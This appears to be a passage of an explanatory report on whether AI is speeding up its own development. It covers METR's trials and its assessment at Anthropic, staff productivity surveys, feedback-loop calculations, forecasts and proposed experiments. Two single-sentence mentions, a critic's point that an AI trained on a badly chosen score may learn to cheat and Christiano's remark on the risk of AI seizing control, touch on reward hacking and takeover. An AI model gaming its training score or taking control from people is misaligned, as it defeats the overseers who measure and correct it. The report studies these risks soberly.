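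Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up profound new fields of mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that many mathematicians also value much more in their subject than solving open problems. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord describes, so it may not need them to improve AI either.

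Cindy Wu, another critic, argues that much of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure. A proof is either valid or not, but an AI trained to raise a badly chosen score may learn to cheat. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several measures that would be hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

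The first measure is already standard in AI training. The last would be far more expensive, because researchers would have to train a new model for every attempt. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano also compares AI research with mathematics. He accepts that AI research is messier and more limited by computing, but points out that automating it attracts much more money and attention.

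Wu also doubts that AI can simply take over producing good training data. Patel cites a study he paid for, by the Princeton student Jerry Han, of progress in pre-training, the stage in which models learn from large collections of text. It found that better data explained more of this progress between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers Wu's doubt well for pre-training, but less convincingly for the later stages, in which models learn from practice environments that still depend on scarce experts.

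Patel has inferred too much from AI's performance in mathematics before. In 2023 he asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI able to win Olympiad gold could do anything a human can. Sanderson expected gold to be just another benchmark, an answer Patel calls wise and correct in a later interview, *Grant Sanderson*. Patel's new argument is more careful because he reasons from mathematics to AI research, which has more in common with mathematics than most jobs do.

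A new theorem does not usually make an AI better at proving the next one, so the recent progress in mathematics is not an example of self-improvement. It shows how quickly AI can master a field, but not how much AI research would speed up after AI had mastered it. Patel expects as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026. Whether that happens depends on the returns to research and on how well AI can work around a shortage of chips.

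### Forecasts of acceleration

Few people have made scorable forecasts about acceleration itself. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

The first evidence suggests that 8% may have been too low. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

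Some people who already expected a fast takeoff were surprised too. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the recent acceleration in benchmark trends and other measures. After METR's report, Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The AI Futures Project had said in August that AI was speeding up research less than in AI 2027, but METR's estimate would put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. These updated forecasts depend heavily on whether METR's report is right.

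The technologist Ramez Naam, a sceptic, argued in a September 2026 article that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating, as summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* METR's report suggests that it had begun to accelerate in late 2025. Naam also argued that AI research has diminishing returns, as did the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimated a model of self-improvement. METR's finding doesn't refute that argument, because progress can speed up for a time even while ideas get harder to find.

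Most other forecasts about takeoff have not yet resolved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that AI will probably be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, who helped estimate r for computer chess, discusses the chance of an intelligence explosion with Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

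| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | August 2025 | AI progress three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts in METR's pilot | August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI research without people by the end of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down | About 33% |
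| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same | Over 50% |

Full automation does not guarantee lasting acceleration, so Clark's prediction could come true without it. Christiano acknowledges that little supports numbers of this kind. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says of a related question, the risk that AI seizes control from humans, that there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to consult, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

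Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to consider this likely in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

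Even the outcome in 2029 will not prove either of them right. If Kokotajlo's probability is 50%, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should trust Kokotajlo 2.5 times as much as Erdil if an explosion happens, and Erdil 1.6 times as much as Kokotajlo if it does not. Erdil also predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those predictions will be easier to check, but they concern what AI can do, so getting them right would be only weak evidence that he is right about acceleration.

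## Can people inside AI companies tell how much AI speeds up their research?

People inside AI companies can only guess how much AI speeds up their research, because nobody does the same task both with and without it. They still have an advantage over outside forecasters, because they see self-improvement firsthand. They use AI every day, remember working without it, and know about unreleased models.

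### A trial in early 2025

Becker and colleagues (2025) tested such guesses for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

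The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning specialists 38%.

With so few developers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup the developers felt. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, such as the size of the projects and their quality standards. They could not rule out that the experiment's design had contributed, but thought it unlikely to be the main cause.

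The measured slowdown no longer applies, because the models are long out of date and the developers had only moderate experience with AI. The more lasting finding is that skilled developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them with work they had just done. They could see whether their code worked, but not how long it would have taken them without AI. They therefore lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

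### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. In February METR (2026) reported that these ten took 18% less time when they could use AI, while the new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero.

METR did not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that required them to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

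A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, reducing the total from 100 hours to 74. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10% instead of 26%.

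Timing the work had also become difficult, because some developers did other things while an AI agent worked, or ran several agents at once. In a progress report on its own work, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest. But it now considers this kind of trial unreliable. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it for comparison.

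### Faster work and more valuable work

In May METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. METR asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and how much AI changed the value of what they produced. The median answer for speed was a threefold gain. The median for value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

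The answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart of some results in an hour instead of 20 hours. That is a twentyfold gain in speed, but without AI the researcher would probably have skipped the chart and lost little. The gain in value is a better measure of how much AI speeds up research, although people find it harder to judge.

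Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was also far from representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

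The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, when the first trial was under way and its participants were working more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But the trial's participants also mistakenly remembered a gain, so the survey respondents' memories could be wrong too.

### What the company figures measure

Anthropic has asked its own employees similar questions. In late 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers, who reported a 50% gain in productivity, according to an O'Reilly article. In April 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported a roughly fourfold gain based on a Slack poll of 130 people.

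Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the fourfold gain were real, Anthropic would do equally well without AI if all its technical staff could somehow fit four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, into every hour. According to the article, such a large gain is very unlikely. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

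Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code raised research output, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree with the analysis. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments, and that AI helps only with code. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research.

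The gain in research output barely depends on that elasticity, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time on it. To produce eight times as much code, they must then be coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for the rest of their job. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same increase.

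The quality of the code matters more. AI probably helps most with unimportant code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. With both corrections, the gain would be about twofold. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5.

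Research also depends on computing power, so a company's progress speeds up by less than its researchers do. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup in research equals the labour gain raised to the power of 0.55. A 2.8-fold labour gain would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold gain.

By that rule, the fourfold gain in the Mythos Preview card would have more than doubled the speed of research. But Anthropic wrote in the same card that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or progress depends even less on their work than the rule assumes.

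OpenAI has published figures about tasks instead of people. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

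These figures don't depend on anyone's memory of working without AI, but they don't measure how much AI speeds up research. An agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of work if its failures are obvious, and much less if a researcher has to check every result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve, then work out why. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and staff numbers, and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 people. Zvi quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

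METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is based largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. People outside the company had not seen those models, so they could reasonably think that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

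METR then looked for the cause of the faster progress. It was confident that the computing power used for training had not started growing faster. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that these could not explain why it had lasted. Anthropic's use of AI had grown throughout the acceleration, and interviews with staff were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's best guess was that AI now caused about 80% of the acceleration.

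This kind of reasoning works only if the list of other causes is complete, and outsiders cannot check whether it is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

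METR lists reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at others. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are.

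The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast. This matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already passed that point, but the two published figures alone are not enough to show it.

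Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the newest internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

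| Period | Gain in productivity that staff reported | Estimate for the company as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 1.5 times | None given |
| April 2026 | About 4 times | "Well short of" twice as fast |
| Mid-2026 | About 6 times | Less than twice as fast |
| October 2026 | About 12 times | 1.9 times as fast (METR) |

The estimates in the last column are not exactly comparable, since Anthropic's cover only the effect of AI and METR's covers every cause. But the reported gains grew eightfold in about a year, while the company's pace roughly doubled. By Greenblatt's rule, a twelvefold gain would make research almost four times as fast. Part of the difference could be because progress also depends on computing power for training, which was growing no faster than before.

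Anthropic's official estimate, by contrast, seems to have been too low. According to Benzinga (2026), the company stated in its August risk report that it did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but that it had become less confident of this because its tests were no longer registering improvements. METR later concluded that the report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's findings but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

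### From felt gains to the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for Anthropic, described at the start, uses the fourfold gain in the Mythos Preview card. They multiply three numbers to find how strong the feedback loop is:

strength = returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5

They set the returns to research at one. The 6.5 means that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by 0.065 points. The strength reaches one at the threshold of 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

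Anthropic's fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16). This gives a strength of 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs.

A loop of that strength can still speed up progress considerably. If AI makes algorithms 1% better, the improved AI adds another 0.56%, that gain adds another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If outside research effort kept growing at a steady rate, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, but they would not keep accelerating. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain itself.

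The result depends on whether the speedup researchers feel is real and when it arrived. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model at the start of the 16 points, was one of the models in METR's first trial, so AI may have helped researchers very little then. Cunningham and colleagues spread the speedup evenly over all 16 points. If most of it came with the last few, the loop is stronger now than their average suggests.

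| True gain in research effort | Spread over 16 points | All in the last 8 points | All in the last 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 2.5 times | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

If the gain were spread evenly, it would have to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold. But a true fourfold gain would be enough if it had all come within the last nine points, as would a twofold gain within the last four and a half points.

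Some evidence suggests that the gain is recent. By Kwa's figures, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and eight times that level in the second quarter of 2026. Under the square-root rule, this means research output rose from about 1.6 to 2.8 times its old level. That would put the loop above the threshold if the company's models gained fewer than about four points over the same period. The doubling in reported productivity between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model would also be enough if it were real and the models were less than four and a half points apart.

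Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more, partly because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But a burst of gains could also be temporary. For example, once AI writes nearly all the code, making it better at coding will help less, and further gains will have to come from the rest of the job.

Two other adjustments would weaken the loop. The calculation treats a fourfold gain in staff output as a fourfold gain in research effort, but research effort also includes computing. Correcting for this with Greenblatt's rule would reduce the loop's strength from 0.56 to 0.31. The assumption about returns to research may also be out of date, because research effort may now be growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold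 in six months. If effort quadrupled each year while efficiency tripled, the returns would fall to about 0.8, which would reduce the original strength from 0.56 to 0.45.

### Two more sceptical estimates

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.8 times. In their terms, Naam's estimate is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which over 16 points would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. That is much less than Anthropic's staff reported, but it is not absurd given how badly developers judged their own speed in 2025.

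Naam bases part of his case on OpenAI's records of its research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models completed, without help, 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon, the length of task they have an 80% chance of completing, was only about 15 minutes, measured by how long a person would take. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's test tasks was three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though he grants that the tasks are not directly comparable.

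The records are good evidence that AI could not yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about how much it helped, because a researcher can benefit even from an agent that needs frequent correction. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly as an assistant. OpenAI's agents have also improved, and their 46% success rate in October implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours.

According to Noahpinion, the economists Garicano and Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. Their model of self-improvement suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

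Their point about spending also applies to METR's report. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but companies also need chips to run AI researchers. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI may therefore come from using more chips to run it, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without more chips.

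## What evidence would test the intuitions?

Many past forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, so they contain little information about how strongly AI feeds back into its own development. The four intuitions can be tested only if the people who hold them say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

| Intuition | What it expects | What would count against it | Who holds the data | How soon it could be known |
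|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating | Once AI does most of the research, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the last, without more staff or chips | Doublings take longer and longer, after allowing for extra staff and chips | AI companies | Up to two years after AI takes over most of the research |
| Progress fades | Each doubling takes longer than the last | Several doublings in a row get shorter, after the same allowance | AI companies | The same |
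| A scarce input sets the limit | With fixed computing for experiments, extra AI labour soon stops helping | Ten times as much AI labour makes research several times as productive | AI companies | Within months, if a company ran the experiment |
| Change is gradual | AI ability and economic output grow without a sudden break | Yearly growth in either one multiplies within a year or two | Benchmark groups for ability, statistics offices for output | Months for ability, years for output |

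The dates are approximate. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, so three doublings would take almost two years, or less if progress accelerates.

No company will stop hiring and buying chips for two years as an experiment, so researchers have to estimate how much progress came from the extra staff and chips. Measuring research effort is therefore as important as measuring its results.

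### Which number is most worth knowing

Tadepalli used the 200,000 simulation runs described earlier to find out which of the model's six inputs matters most. A software intelligence explosion happened in 49% of the runs, so without knowing anything about a particular run, the best forecast is a 49% chance. If an explosion counts as 1 and no explosion as 0, this forecast is always off by about a half. Uncertainty is measured by the forecast's average squared error, which is therefore about 0.25.

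Now suppose the forecaster learns only how fast efficiency improves in each run. No explosion happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest improvement, while 85% of the fastest fifth had one. Giving these runs different probabilities lowers the forecaster's average squared error to about 0.14. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress therefore removes 45% of the uncertainty.

Knowing the other five inputs instead would remove 24%. Removing the remaining 31% requires knowing all six, because the outcome depends on how the inputs combine. For example, fast efficiency progress means less if research effort is growing even faster.

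Growth in research staff is the most useful of the other five, removing 11% by itself. The growth rate of METR's time horizon, one of the most closely watched figures in AI, removes almost nothing, because its plausible range is narrow and capability already improves fast enough in most runs.

These percentages depend on the model and on the ranges Tadepalli chose. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot show the value of learning whether that computing power is a bottleneck.

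Outsiders infer efficiency largely from prices. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when companies accept lower profits, or when they spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. A company could avoid these problems by recording how much computation each new model needs to match an old score. These measurements would have to be precise, because Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is only 7% above the threshold.

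### Experiments on researchers and computing

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that theory and historical data have already yielded most of what they can. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both the computing and the labour each team gets. Randomisation matters because companies normally give more resources to projects that already look promising, so simply comparing teams with more and fewer resources would be misleading.

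Such an experiment would estimate σ, which measures how well labour can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu could not settle its value with historical prices. The table shows how much research output would rise if a team got more labour but no more computing for experiments, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
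|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times | 30 times |

Doubling a team's labour would show whether σ is close to zero, but not whether it is above or below one. For that, an experimenter would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 41% gain, and research output is hard to measure that precisely. A tenfold increase in labour would make these cases much easier to distinguish.

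Cunningham and colleagues call the full experiment expensive but do not estimate its cost. A company would have to move staff and chips away from the projects it considers best, probably for months. Hiring ten times as many people for some teams would be impractical.

A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead. Giving a team of ten people ten times as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher used in October would cost about $14 million over 60 working days. It would also be more relevant to a takeoff, because a takeoff would multiply AI labour but not human labour. But it would test only today's AI, and a more capable AI might learn more from each experiment.

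The quickest test is to ask research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, or with twice as much of both. The answer about doubling both shows how much teams lose by duplicating work. If progress would be 1.52 times as fast, λ is 0.6. Comparing that answer with the other two shows how much a shortage of either input would hold research back. The survey would take only a few hours of managers' time, but they would be guessing about teams they have never run, and staff have already given unreliable estimates of how much AI helps them.

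Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle to self-improvement. Researchers with modest budgets could run the smaller tests, but checking the result at the largest scale would require enough computing power to train a leading model.

Ho and Whitfill also propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with every combination of old and new data and old and new algorithms, then see which change helps most. They would consider an explosion less likely if data explained most of the progress. That conclusion would be weaker if AI could produce the better data itself.

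### Comparing one model with the next

The most direct test of the feedback loop would be to measure how much a better model raises research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold.

A company could measure the benefit of extra capability by randomly assigning each task to the newer or the older model. Staff would probably accept this more readily than working without AI, which recruits for METR's research increasingly refused to do.

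If the data were as noisy as those from METR's first trial, a company would need a trial of about 8,000 tasks to reduce the margin of error to half the difference between a 15% gain and the earlier figure of 9% for past models. Comparing models four points apart would take only about 500 tasks, because those gains would compound to about 75% and 41%.

Even then, the trial would measure how much faster people finish tasks, not how much faster the company makes discoveries.

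### What companies could publish

Forethought points out that AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions. Some useful figures would not require an experiment.

| Figure | What it would help to show | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers | How fast research effort is growing | Estimates for staff and experiments, but almost nothing for AI researchers |
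| Computing used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving | Uncertain estimates |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Whether progress depends on a growing supply of chips | One estimate of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest |
| Generation times | How quickly one improvement can lead to the next | Rough estimates, such as three months for training |
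| Share of each research task that AI can do | Which work still depends on people | Company-wide totals |

A company that spends its money well will shift it between staff and chips until an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress either way. Each input's share of spending therefore shows how much weight it should have, so Cunningham and colleagues use these shares as weights when they average the growth rates of all the inputs.

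Suppose staff and computing for experiments triple in a year, while the computing that runs AI researchers grows 100-fold. Total research effort grows about 3.2-fold if AI researchers account for 2% of spending, and sixfold if they account for 20%. If algorithmic efficiency also triples that year, the returns to research would be 0.94 with the 2% share and 0.61 with the 20% share. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth, because no company publishes the share of spending that goes to AI researchers.

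Even the figures for experiments are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used one third as much computing as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for its final training runs in 2024. The two figures may not cover the same things, which is another reason for companies to publish their own figures.

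According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals. The full list would let researchers measure AI's share of the work directly, instead of inferring it from a few long test tasks.

Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for main training and for the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. Doubling times can't replace these reports, because a loop that doubles AI's ability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, yet people have half as long to react between generations in the monthly loop.

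Companies have reasons to keep such figures secret, since the figures could help competitors. Cunningham and colleagues tried to choose measures that companies could feasibly share.

### What no measurement can show in advance

Ord counts returns above one as evidence for an explosion and returns below one as evidence against it, although measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out infinite growth. The evidence is limited, and when returns are close to one, the outcome depends on differences too small for today's rough measures of AI ability to detect. Ord would also look at whether returns are rising and how much further generation times can fall.

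Data from before AI takes over research may also be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, and we cannot tell from past progress what they would have found.

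The usual way of estimating returns could even wrongly suggest that progress is fading at the start of a takeoff. It divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, which gives the right answer only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Suppose the true returns are 1.2, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, and research effort has been tripling every year. If AI labour suddenly makes effort grow tenfold a year, efficiency takes time to catch up. The estimate falls to 0.57 at first and is still only 0.94 a year later, even though the true returns have not changed.

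Watching for a visible acceleration has its own problems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. It compares how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

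Progress can be fast while this number is below one, and the number can rise above one before anyone notices an acceleration. If the number were 1.2 and each cycle took half a year, the effect of a small gain would take at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the company did. The number can also fall below one again as discoveries get harder, so a real acceleration might be temporary. Burtsev chose the model's values to illustrate these possibilities, not to forecast which will happen.

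Studying one company at a time could miss the loop. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Burtsev therefore wants to measure how improvements spread between companies as well as within them.

The evidence might also arrive too late. METR published its finding of faster progress at Anthropic about a year after the acceleration began. If the first doubling took one month, the accelerating version of the ten-doubling example would finish in less time than that. Monthly reports would reduce the delay, but the first three doublings would take only about 2.8 months, so AI would already be eight times as efficient by the time the reports showed a trend.
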